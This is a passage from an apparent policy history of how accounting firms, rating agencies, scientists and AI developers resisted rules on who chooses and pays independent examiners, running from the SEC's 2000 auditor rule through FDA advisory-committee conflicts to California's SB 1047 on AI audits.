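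The two sides also disagreed about whether the SEC needed proof of harm before restricting consulting. Opponents pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting led to worse audits. The SEC replied that such proof would rarely exist, because influence on judgement is subtle and firms don't publish the evidence. Robert Morgenthau, Manhattan's district attorney, testified that in most of his cases he could not tell whether money had affected an auditor's opinion. The SEC compared the demand for proof to asking whether every breach of a fire code had caused a fire. If the evidence is nearly always hidden, requiring it in advance amounts to rejecting the rule, but accepting that reasoning without limit would justify almost any restriction. Some commenters wanted a ban on all consulting for audit clients, but the SEC did not go that far.

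Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron, wrote to Levitt to oppose the rule. In *Letter from Kenneth Lay*, Lay (2000) said that having one firm audit the accounts and review internal controls was cheaper and more effective than the usual division of labour. Frontline, which published the letter, reports that David Duncan, the Arthur Andersen partner responsible for Enron's audit, secretly helped write it after consulting the firm's Washington lobbyist.

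### Members of Congress step in

Members of Congress began pressing the SEC before it had published a proposal. In April 2000, Tom Bliley, Michael Oxley and Billy Tauzin, who led the House Commerce Committee and its subcommittees, warned of possible hearings on how the SEC oversaw accountants. Their letter, published by Frontline as *Letter from House Commerce Committee* (2000), came with questions that took the SEC weeks to answer. Senators on the Banking Committee then sent a letter of their own, whose signatories included the Republican chairman, Phil Gramm, and two Democrats, Charles Schumer and Evan Bayh.

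Levitt told Frontline that legislators also used the SEC's budget against him. He wanted to raise his employees' pay, which was about a third lower than at other financial regulators, and some committee members told him this was out of the question while he pursued the rule. Others warned that Congress might attach a rider, a clause added to a spending bill, that would withhold money from the SEC or delay the rule until after he left. According to Levitt, the House leaders predicted that somebody would propose the rider but never threatened to do so themselves. Gramm made the same prediction but promised to try to stop it.

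By Levitt's count, the accounting industry hired at least seven lobbying firms. He believed that campaign contributions had won over legislators who had never before thought about auditing, though he was inferring their motives. Senator Robert Bennett explained his opposition differently, saying that in business he had hired his own auditor as a consultant and thought it had saved him money.

On 16 October Levitt asked Congress not to intervene. He was already meeting the three opposing firms, which he later recalled had approached him for a compromise. On 2 November, following up a conversation with Levitt, Oxley (2000) wrote that the two sides had seemed very close to agreement a week earlier but that the talks had since stalled. He warned that continued stalemate would make members of Congress more likely to force the SEC to take further comments, especially if the budget dispute with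 the White House dragged on, and he urged Levitt to settle. His letter is better evidence of pressure than Levitt's later memories because Oxley wrote and signed it during the negotiations.

On 15 November, the commissioners voted unanimously for a compromise. A company could still hire its auditor to design and install financial computer systems, but it had to disclose the fees and involve its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. The compromise kept narrower limits on valuation and internal-audit work, with a grace period until August 2002. *SEC Votes On Auditor independence Rule; Small Firms Protected* (Miller, 2000) listed avoiding a blanket ban on computer work among the AICPA's main aims. Accountancy Age nevertheless called the outcome a victory for Levitt, who later regretted the deal.

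The same rule also loosened limits on share ownership, with little controversy. Earlier rules had treated an auditor as conflicted if any partner in the firm owned shares in the client, even a partner in another city who had never seen the accounts. The SEC narrowed this to people who could influence the audit, and Arthur Andersen supported the general idea. A firm could oppose one independence rule and support the reform of another, depending on what each cost and whether it addressed a real risk.

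### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that Enron had paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting on top of the audit fee. Levitt put the total at more than a million dollars a week, which implies about $25 million for the audit. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* also says that Andersen earned more from consulting and other non-audit work than from the audit.

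Arthur Andersen had told the SEC that good audits required close knowledge of the client, and it had that knowledge at Enron. Its staff worked in Enron's building and did much of the company's internal auditing, so ignorance of the client can't fully explain why the audits failed. One of the schemes that ruined Enron involved entities called the Raptors, which promised to cover losses on its investments. Their main assets were claims on Enron's own shares, so Enron was insuring itself. U.S. Senate investigators found that Arthur Andersen had advocated the accounting method, then decided that it broke accounting rules and required a correction that cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Enron's directors told the investigators that they had never heard of the firm's repeated concerns about the Raptors.

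The role of the consulting fees is harder to determine. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that there was not enough information to decide whether high fees had swayed Arthur Andersen's judgement. A complete ban on the consulting in 2000 would have roughly halved the money Andersen stood to lose by angering Enron, leaving about $25 million a year at stake.

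Congress passed a ban anyway. Section 201 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, forbids auditors to sell their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management services, investment banking, legal services or the design of financial computer systems. The ban included the computer work that Levitt had conceded in 2000. Other services, including tax advice, need the audit committee's approval in advance, and a new regulator can grant exemptions case by case. The Act is named partly after Oxley, who had pressed Levitt to compromise. As James Q. Wilson's theory would predict, a scandal led Congress to pass within months a ban that the SEC had failed to win by argument.

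The new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also replaced the profession's self-regulation. In May 2000 the heads of KPMG, Deloitte and Arthur Andersen had defended the old system, noting that the large firms had financed its Public Oversight Board for 23 years and denying any wish to cut off the money (Butler, Copeland and Grafton 2000). But a firm that pays voluntarily can change its mind, so the Act charged public companies a compulsory fee in proportion to their market value. A company worth one percent of the total value of all the companies that pay owes one percent of the amount to be raised, and it can't withhold the money if it dislikes an inspection.

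This levy pooled money for the regulator that inspects auditors, but companies still paid for their own audits. Romano (2004) objected that the research available to Congress didn't support the Act's rules on corporate governance and that politics after the scandal explained them better. Her criticism is strongest against the claim that the bans were proven remedies, but it doesn't refute the SEC's argument that proof in advance was too much to ask.

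The crisis also made auditors scarcer. A federal jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing by the end of August, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the firm's clients had gone elsewhere. The conviction had reduced the Big Five audit firms to four, which left large companies with less choice and made the next proposal harder to carry out.

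### The proposal to make companies change auditors

A company that can't keep its auditor indefinitely has less power to reward a lenient one. Soon after the Enron scandal, British ministers considered requiring companies to change audit firms about every seven years. The four remaining large firms replied that mandatory rotation could double the cost of audits and reduce their quality, according to The Independent's *Big Four come out fighting as audit changes loom after Andersen scandal*. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required changes of the lead partner on an audit, but it only commissioned a study of mandatory firm rotation.

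The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board revived the question in 2011, when it asked for comments on limiting how many consecutive years a firm could audit the same company. The board reasoned that a large company may keep an auditor for decades, so each year the auditor risks losing many years of future fees. With a fixed term, the auditor would know that the fees must end and that another firm would soon see its work.

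The large audit firms wrote in to oppose the idea, as did many companies and audit-committee members. Some investors and former regulators supported it. The opponents mainly argued that a new auditor doesn't know the company's systems or where past problems arose, so she is more likely to miss something in her first years. While she learns, she must also rely heavily on the managers she is supposed to check.

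Unlike the talent argument of 2000, the knowledge argument describes a loss that nearly every change of auditor would cause. The size of the loss depends on how long a new auditor takes to learn the company's business and how often companies must change auditors. If a new firm needed two years to become fully effective, a ten-year limit would mean two weaker years in every ten, and a five-year limit would mean two in every five. Good handover files would shorten the learning period. But even in the remaining eight or three years, when the auditor knew the company better, it might still be lenient. The knowledge argument therefore supports a long limit on an auditor's term better than it supports no limit.

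Better handovers couldn't fix the shortage of large audit firms. A multinational company needed an auditor with staff in many countries, which usually meant one of four firms. If a rotation rule forced it to leave one of them, and the consulting ban ruled out another because the company was buying consulting from it, only two remained. Either rule would have been easier to satisfy without the other.

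In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill, by a wide margin and with votes from both parties, that would have barred the board from requiring rotation. The Senate didn't pass it, but the board gave up the project anyway, and by early 2014 its chairman was saying that no work on it was under way. Hostile comments had already given the board reason to doubt the rule, and the House vote showed how little support it would have in Congress. Lawmakers in the European Union considered the same loss of knowledge and accepted it, adopting mandatory rotation in 2014.

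### How issuers choose their raters

A company or bank that wants to issue bonds usually pays a credit-rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. The agency studies the issuer's finances, often including confidential information, and publishes a grade. Investors once paid for these grades by subscription, but the large American agencies began charging issuers in the 1970s. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch produce most ratings.

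An agency paid by the issuer has a reason to please it, but letting the issuer choose which rating to publish can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make unbiased estimates of a bond's safety, with independent errors that follow the same bell curve. If the issuer shows investors only the most favourable estimate, that estimate will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too high. Correcting this would require someone other than the issuer to select the agency, and paying the agencies from a common fund wouldn't be enough.

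In 2010, after highly rated mortgage securities had failed in the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. It would have created a board under the SEC to assign the first rating of each structured security, a bond backed by a bundle of loans, to a qualified agency. The issuer would no longer have chosen that agency, but it would still have paid for the rating and could have bought more. Some now propose the same method for AI auditors.

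The Senate adopted the amendment with votes from both parties, but negotiators from the two chambers then turned it into an instruction to the SEC to study the problem and consider an assignment system. Critics argued that an agency guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an official assignment for an official endorsement. Franken's supporters could answer that the existing competition was for issuers' approval. The SEC's staff produced the study and the commission held a public discussion, but by 2014 there was still no assignment system. The delay had blocked the proposal without anyone in Congress having to vote against independent raters.

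### July 2010: the agencies refuse consent

The Dodd-Frank Act also changed the agencies' legal liability. Issuers must give investors a formal document describing the bonds. An expert whose opinion appears in it, such as an auditor, has to consent and can be sued if the opinion is misleading. An SEC rule had exempted credit ratings until the Act repealed it in July 2010. The agencies immediately refused to consent.

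For many bonds, the issuer could leave the rating out of the document. But another SEC rule required public offerings of asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to state any rating on which the sale depended. Issuers of these securities couldn't lawfully omit the rating or include it without the agencies' consent, so new public offerings stopped. Within days, the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against it for leaving the ratings out. The relief was temporary at first, but the SEC later extended it indefinitely.

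Experts have often warned that they will withdraw if a rule becomes too strict, and here the rating agencies partly did. They went on rating bonds and collecting fees, but refused to let their ratings appear in a document that exposed them to lawsuits. The refusal therefore hurt issuers far more than it hurt the agencies. The agencies also had leverage because government rules had made a rating a condition of the sale and left issuers with few agencies to turn to.

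The agencies were resisting liability, and the repeal still let issuers choose and pay them. The episode doesn't show that raters would have left the market if the Franken amendment had passed, because an assignment system would have brought some agencies new business. Still, the episode shows that a legislature takes a risk when it requires an opinion without making sure that anyone will supply it on the new terms. The SEC could have waited longer to see whether the agencies would give in, but the delay would have hurt car buyers and lenders.

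### Evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings

The disputes in Washington produced many predictions about what would happen if companies no longer chose and paid their examiners. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

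Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers randomly divided plants into two groups. One group continued under the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians also returned to some plants without warning to repeat the measurements, and auditors later earned more if their readings matched. Because the division was random, differences between the groups could be attributed to the new system rather than to the kind of plant that volunteers for reform.

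Under the old arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, but repeat measurements often found pollution above it. Auditors in the new system reported far fewer false passes. The plants they examined also cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report. This is strong evidence that auditors had been skewing their findings to suit the people who paid them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment of auditors, pooled payment and rechecking were introduced together.

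Some of the parts would work better than others in a market with very few examiners. Pooled payment would work even with one examiner, because no company could threaten to withhold its fee. Assignment needs at least two, and three would be enough to stop a company from picking the most lenient. Rechecking would be much harder. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but a second opinion on a complex judgement needs another scarce expert, who may have trained with the first. A regulator may also hesitate to dismiss a careless examiner if there is nobody to replace her, and the rating agencies showed in 2010 that a small group can refuse the terms.

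John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied a market that already had few examiners. Moody's began charging bond issuers in the 1970s, a few years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) compares the gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too. Moody's ratings served as a benchmark, so a general improvement in bond quality would not by itself have changed the gap.

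While investors still paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than those of Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where the agency had more to gain from leniency, those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. A scarcity of examiners doesn't prevent us from applying this result, since two agencies were enough to produce it. But the study covers only the change in who paid. It didn't test assigning agencies to bonds at random, and issuers could choose among agencies after the change. The gap between the two agencies' ratings also doesn't show which were accurate. Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh before the change, but if it was only correcting that, there is no obvious reason why the correction would have favoured the issuers expected to pay the most.

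## Scientists and patient groups against conflict-of-interest rules, 2003 to 2020

In American medicine, some of the opposition to stricter conflict-of-interest rules came from government employees and patient advocates, whereas the accounting firms and rating agencies that fought stricter rules were defending their own fees. Government scientists campaigned in 2005 against limits on their shareholdings and outside work. In 2011, patient groups joined drug companies in asking for looser conflict rules for official advisory committees. Environmental scientists later went to court over a rule that kept them off an agency's boards because the agency had funded their research.

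### Consulting and shareholdings at the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, pays for research at universities and employs scientists in its own laboratories. According to Science News' *NIH tightens its ethics rules*, news stories starting in 2003 alleged that hundreds of these scientists had consulted for or owned stock in companies that might benefit from NIH support.

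The NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, announced strict new rules on 1 February 2005, after internal and congressional investigations. They took effect two days later, before the public could comment. NIH employees could no longer consult for drug companies, hospitals or health insurers, even without pay. About 6,000 senior employees had to sell all their shares in drug and biotechnology companies. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the other 12,000 or so, including secretaries and landscapers, would have had to sell any such stock worth more than $15,000.

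The ban on consulting addressed the conduct that had caused the scandal. The stock rule went much further, because it also covered employees such as landscapers, who have no say in which drugs the NIH studies.

A group of senior researchers called the Assembly of Scientists led the opposition. The group wrote that the rules would "severely and irreparably compromise the NIH's mission", as Agres reported in *NIH sees fight on ethics rules*. It hired a law firm, and by April it had asked a federal appeals court to review the rules. The group argued that the rules placed an unfair financial burden on employees and would make it harder to recruit and keep researchers. Universities competed for the same researchers and often let them consult.

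The scientists also had money at stake. Howard Young, a microbiologist on the Assembly's executive committee, had taken stock options from a viral-research firm, which the NIH's earlier rules allowed. His options are a reason to look at what the Assembly was willing to accept, though they don't show that he was wrong about recruitment.

In March the Assembly proposed alternative rules. Ezekiel Emanuel, an NIH bioethicist who helped to write them, wanted restrictions to depend on an employee's influence over funding and research, according to Relias Media's *Assembly continues to fight COI rules*. The proposed rules would have barred the NIH's leaders and the staff who administered grants from owning any stock in drug, biotechnology or device companies. But the Assembly also wanted most researchers to be allowed to consult for outside organisations again, which would have brought back much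 of the practice that started the scandal.

*Ethics Rules Slammed By NIH Scientists, Institute Directors, Societies, Senators* (Goldberg, 2005) describes criticism of the NIH's ethics rules from scientific societies, the heads of NIH institutes and the senators who set the agency's budget. The director of the National Cancer Institute said the rules were hurting recruitment and retention and cited the departure of one scientist, Lance Liotta.

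Zerhouni agreed to loosen the rules on stock but not those on consulting. He told a hearing that the philosophy behind the rules would suit "a regulatory agency rather than a scientific agency", according to KFF Health News' *NIH Director Zerhouni Says He Will Seek Changes in New Conflict-of-Interest Rules*. The distinction has some merit, because an official who approves drugs can change a company's value with one decision, while most laboratory scientists can't. But some NIH scientists run trials of companies' products, and their position differs little from a regulator's.

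The final rule came in August and required only about 200 senior officials and their families to sell holdings above $15,000 in any one affected company. About 6,000 employees had to disclose more about their finances, and the NIH could still order individual sales where it found a conflict, as MDedge reported. The rule kept the ban on consulting for industry.

The NIH kept the consulting ban, so later surveys can partly test the warning about retention. In an NIH survey in 2006, nearly 40 percent of the scientists doing hands-on research said the rules had led them to look for other jobs or consider it. Darren Zinner, Eric Campbell and colleagues later surveyed NIH scientists and reported in 2010 that far fewer had industry ties than before. Most of the scientists thought the rules were too strict, but their research output had not clearly suffered. Thinking about leaving is much easier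 than leaving, so the first survey probably overstated the danger. But output figures for those who stayed don't measure how many good candidates never applied.

### How the FDA used waivers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices Americans may buy. Before some decisions, it asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. The company that makes the drug under review is called the sponsor.

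These experts often have ties to the sponsor or to its competitors. The FDA can let them take part by granting a waiver. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* says it may do so if the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the adviser's work, or if the government's need for the adviser outweighs the conflict. A heart specialist with $5,000 of the sponsor's stock might qualify on the first ground, and one of the few experts on a rare disease might qualify on the second.

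The waivers drew criticism partly because there were so many. A committee of the Institute of Medicine found that the law treated so many kinds of relationships as disqualifying that it affected almost every adviser. The FDA therefore had to consider waivers for nearly every meeting, which made the system look compromised. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) counted the conflicts disclosed at 221 FDA drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser had a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but the FDA excluded members because of a conflict only about 1 percent of the time.

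In 2007 Congress limited the share of participating advisers who could have waivers. By 2010 the limit was about 13 percent. The FDA also barred experts with financial conflicts of $50,000 or more, a policy that MinnPost (2011) dates to 2008. Before that, investments automatically excluded an adviser only if they exceeded $100,000 in one affected company or 15 percent of the adviser's net worth.

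The cap limited how many conflicted experts the FDA could use, while the $50,000 rule excluded particular people. In the dispute that followed, people often treated the two restrictions as one.

### The complaint about empty seats

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told a House committee in July 2011 that the agency struggled to recruit qualified advisers. It had sometimes postponed meetings because detailed reviews of nominees' finances had disqualified them. Later that month the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, suggested to the consumer group Public Citizen that the conflict-of-interest rules might need loosening. In 2010 she had told her staff to "search far and wide" for experts without conflicts.

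Industry groups made the same complaint. Richard Pops, the head of the drug company Alkermes, spoke for the biotechnology association BIO at a congressional hearing. He said the FDA had failed to consistently recruit highly qualified advisers because of "arbitrary limits and unnecessarily restrictive interpretations" of the conflict rules, as Alex Philippidis reported in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. Pfizer's Geno Germano testified that the advisory committees needed improvement in fields with few experts.

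Some patient groups wanted the change too. The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) represents people whose diseases may have only a handful of specialists. NORD (2012) later counted the revised conflict rules among the new law's benefits, because the old rules had kept rare-disease doctors and patient advocates off committees.

Other patient advocates disagreed. The Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *Letter to Dr. Margaret Hamburg, FDA Commissioner* (2011) opposed any loosening of the rules and asked for stronger ones, on behalf of patient, consumer and scientific-integrity advocates. Public Citizen and the watchdog Project On Government Oversight agreed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, went further and nominated more than 60 scientists for the vacancies, according to RAPS, a society for drug and device regulation professionals.

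POGO (2011), the watchdog's letter to Hamburg, attacked the patient groups' independence, saying that many of them, like many doctors and medical societies, took money from drug companies. Lurie and colleagues had found at least 32 cases of patient groups testifying at FDA hearings with funding from a company that the outcome could affect. Such funding gives a group an interest in pleasing its donors, but it doesn't prove that NORD held its view for that reason. Patients with a rare disease have an obvious reason of their own to want its few specialists to take part.

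The law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies was due for renewal in 2012, which gave Congress a convenient bill in which to change the conflict-of-interest rules. Pink Sheet's *Conflict-Of-Interest Policy Relaxation For FDA Cmtes. Could Be Easy PDUFA Add-on* (2011) describes industry and patient advocates pushing for looser rules while consumer groups pressed the FDA to keep the existing ones. In the House, Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a bill to remove the limit on waivers. In the Senate, two Democrats and a Republican proposed putting the FDA under the same conflict-of-interest policy as other federal agencies.

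Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, then withdrew her support for repealing the cap on waivers. On 1 February 2012 she told a House subcommittee that the FDA was not "bumping up against our cap" and that she saw no major need for legislation. Congress repealed the cap anyway, effective that October. Medical Xpress' *Conflict-of-interest restrictions needed to ensure strong FDA review, analysis suggests* (2013) says the repeal was seen as one of the drug industry's top priorities for the law.

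### Was there a shortage of experts?

The FDA never came close to the cap on waivers. It granted them to fewer than 5 percent of participating advisers, when the law allowed about 13 percent. The cap therefore can't have forced the FDA to leave seats empty, although some experts might not have volunteered because they expected a long financial review.

The $50,000 rule and the financial reviews better explain the difficulties that Woodcock described. But the FDA had set the $50,000 limit itself and could have relaxed it without Congress. The repeal removed the restriction that the evidence showed had the least effect.

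The vacancy figures are harder to interpret. According to POGO, 33 percent of the seats on the FDA's committees were empty in 2009, and 23 percent by the summer of 2011. Philippidis reports 19 percent for October 2011. The FDA had therefore filled many seats while the cap was in force, though it was still far from its goal of no more than 10 percent vacant. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* then reported vacancies as high as 24 percent during the 2012 fiscal year, which began that October. Some published rates are also doubtful. Drug Discovery News gave 23 percent for March 2011, with 608 seats filled and 138 vacant, but these numbers work out to 18.5 percent.

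An empty seat doesn't prove that nobody suitable exists, since the agency may have been slow to ask candidates or check their finances, or the candidates may have been too busy. A filled seat is also weak evidence that the member is the best available expert. A better test would be whether the people whom the FDA rejected over their finances knew more about the drug in question than their replacements did.

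POGO cited research suggesting that many independent experts were available. In a survey of 2,914 academics, almost half had no relationship with industry, and about a third of those were full professors. Of the people who wrote a set of American heart-disease guidelines, 44 percent had no financial conflict. The 2006 study found that conflict rates on FDA committees ranged from 10 percent on the reproductive health committee to 51 percent on the anaesthetics committee, and seven of the sixteen committees had rates of 20 percent or less.

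These figures make a general shortage unlikely, but there could still be one for rare diseases. If only ten doctors in the country treat a condition and eight have worked on the sponsor's trials, the thousands of independent heart specialists can't replace them. Allowing more waivers wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Philippidis notes that the FDA couldn't give a waiver to the principal investigator (lead researcher) of a trial of the product under review. The doctors who knew a new drug best might therefore have been kept off the committee even without the cap.

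An FDA spokesperson told the trade magazine MM&M that the agency had usually found the experts it needed but had postponed a few meetings to look for more. McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005) surveyed 92 members of 11 FDA advisory committees. The members thought the process was impartial but acknowledged that qualified, disinterested people were hard to recruit.

### Whether paid advisers vote differently

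At one FDA committee meeting in 2005, advisers' financial ties to drug makers seemed to have a very large effect on their votes. The committee was considering the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for advisers without conflicts. If only advisers without conflicts had voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

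Lurie and colleagues found a much weaker pattern at earlier meetings. They identified 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no vote on a drug and recalculated the results without the conflicted advisers. Excluding advisers with any kind of conflict made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. No result changed from approval to rejection or the reverse. Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that the existing policy worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which wanted tighter rules, but his study gave opponents of tighter rules one of their best arguments.

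The researchers also compared individual votes within the same meeting. They had to leave out unanimous votes and meetings where no adviser had a conflict, so their comparison covering all kinds of conflict used 23 meetings. Advisers with a conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without one.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She reported her results as odds ratios. If half of the advisers without ties vote yes, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises the chance of a yes vote from 50 to about 60 percent. The last column of the table converts each result in the same way.

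| Study | Adviser's tie | Result | Chance of a yes vote if it is 50% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | To the sponsor | Relative risk 0.74, not significant | 37% |
| Lurie and colleagues | To a competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | 60% |
| Lurie and colleagues | To either | Relative risk 1.10 | 55% |
| Pham-Kanter | To the sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 | 60% |
| Pham-Kanter | To the sponsor and its competitors | Odds ratio 1.16, not significant | 54% |
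| Pham-Kanter | Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | Odds ratio 4.97 | 83% |

The result for competitors in the 2006 study is odd, because an adviser paid by a rival company would, if anything, have a reason to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggested that people who work with any drug company may be more sympathetic to the industry. They also noted that their result for sponsors came from only eleven meetings, and that the FDA might already have screened out the advisers with the worst ties to sponsors.

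Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a tie to only one company matters more than industry money in general. An adviser who works for several competing companies can lose one client and keep the others, and may not favour any of them. An adviser who sits only on the sponsor's advisory board is closer to that one company. A rule that counts both advisers as conflicted, or that totals what companies pay them, does not capture this difference.

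Neither study shows that the payments changed anyone's mind. Companies may prefer to hire experts who already think well of their drugs, and some of these experts would have voted yes without a fee. If an expert already admired the drug, making her give up her consulting contract won't change her vote, but excluding her from the committee will remove it.

A later study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, advisers with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. The advisers' expertise and other characteristics were more strongly related to their votes. The evidence therefore supports strict limits on close ties to the sponsor better than it supports excluding everyone who has ever worked with industry.

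### Research grants as a conflict of interest

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issued a directive that barred anyone with an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. Scientists with grants had to give up either the grant or the seat. Pruitt argued that scientists who depended on the agency for money could not give it independent advice. The directive exempted grants to state, tribal and local governments, and it did not bar people who worked for, or took money from, companies that the EPA regulated.

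A grant can create a conflict of interest, because a researcher who hopes for another one may hesitate to criticise the agency, or may favour regulations that create demand for her research. But the EPA usually awarded grants through competition and scientific review, and it didn't pay researchers to reach a given conclusion. A company that hires a consultant to challenge a pollution limit has a much clearer interest in what the consultant concludes.

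Scientists objected that the EPA gave its grants to leading researchers on pollution and health, so the directive removed many of the best-qualified advisers while industry-funded members could stay. Opponents of the NIH and FDA rules had also made the argument from expertise, but they said that separation went too far, while critics of the EPA directive said that it applied to only one side.

Suppose a committee must choose its members from ten experts. Five have only agency grants, three only consult for industry, one does both and one does neither. A ban on grant-holders removes six people, and three of the remaining four consult for industry. A ban on industry consultants removes four people, and five of the remaining six have agency grants. Banning both groups leaves one expert. Both rules are meant to make the committee independent, but the choice between them largely determines whose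 views it hears.

An official can therefore use a conflict rule to remove advisers whose conclusions are unwelcome, without disputing those conclusions. The directive's effect doesn't prove this was Pruitt's motive. Stronger evidence is that the directive treated grants and industry money differently, because a concern about financial independence would apply to both. The removal of CAISI's director in 2026 raised a similar question about AI testing.

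Courts rejected the directive in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York ruled for the environmental group NRDC because the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the ban, and in April she struck it down. A federal appeals court in Washington also ruled against the EPA that month, in a case brought by Physicians for Social Responsibility and others, because the agency had not justified departing from earlier ethics policy. The EPA later said it would not appeal the New York decision. The rulings left open whether a research grant can be a conflict of interest, so an administration with a better explanation could try again.

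The Union of Concerned Scientists had also sued over the directive. Six years earlier, it had defended strict rules at the FDA and offered its own nominees to show that such rules could work. The two positions are consistent if the group was concerned about money from companies that a decision would affect. A critic could reply that it found conflicts only in the money of people it usually opposed. Either way, the group judged conflict rules by the kind of tie they covered, not only by how strict they were.

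### Conflicts that the FDA counts differently

The FDA still treats some ties to drug companies as less serious than others. Its committees include patient and consumer representatives, who seldom receive money from drug companies themselves but often help to run groups that the companies fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings of FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an organisation that had drug-company funding that year. At 11 percent, some of that money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

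The FDA's draft guidance treats this kind of relationship as an "appearance issue", which does not require the representative to step aside. The FDA can authorise her to take part, but it has never published these authorisations, although it does publish its waivers for formal conflicts. A cardiologist with stock in the sponsor may therefore need a public waiver, while the director of a patient group that the sponsor helps to fund may not. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether such funding affects votes, and patients may have their own good reasons to support a drug.

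## AI, 2023 to 2026: developers and investors against mandatory testing

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test their models before release. When state legislators tried to require outside examination by law, developers and investors argued mainly about who should be liable for harm, which government should regulate, and whether the tests were good enough. They said much less about who should choose and pay the examiner, the question that had divided accountants and rating agencies.

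### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, assess whether its model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that did not comply.

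The final text would also have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. A state agency was to write binding rules for these audits by 2027, partly to protect the auditors' independence. Under the bill itself, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, so the serious argument about separating auditors from developers would have come later, when the agency drafted its rules.

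Earlier versions of the bill would have created a specialised regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside California's Department of Technology. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the division and to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. An Assembly committee made both changes in mid-August. The amended bill gave some of the division's work to an existing agency, advised by a nine-member board with one seat for the AI industry and another for open-source developers. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

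Investors were more hostile. In June, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, sent a letter objecting to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. More than a hundred start-ups also signed it. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, wrote that the bill's shifting thresholds would burden start-ups. NVCA (2024), an August letter from the National Venture Capital Association, predicted that the bill would harm innovation and California's economy. In September, on behalf of hundreds of venture firms and the companies they own, NVCA asked the governor to veto the bill.

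In its letter, Meta defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and complained that the bill relied on standards that didn't yet exist. Google questioned whether developers could technically meet some of the requirements. OpenAI wrote in August that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of the state. A joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024) made the more basic objection that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Some federal legislators also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still saw substantial problems in its structure.

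The companies sent these letters to stop or change a bill, so the letters are lobbying as well as a record of the companies' positions. Their main objections concerned liability, open-weight release and which level of government should regulate AI. The letters are poor evidence of what the companies thought about auditors' fees or shareholdings.

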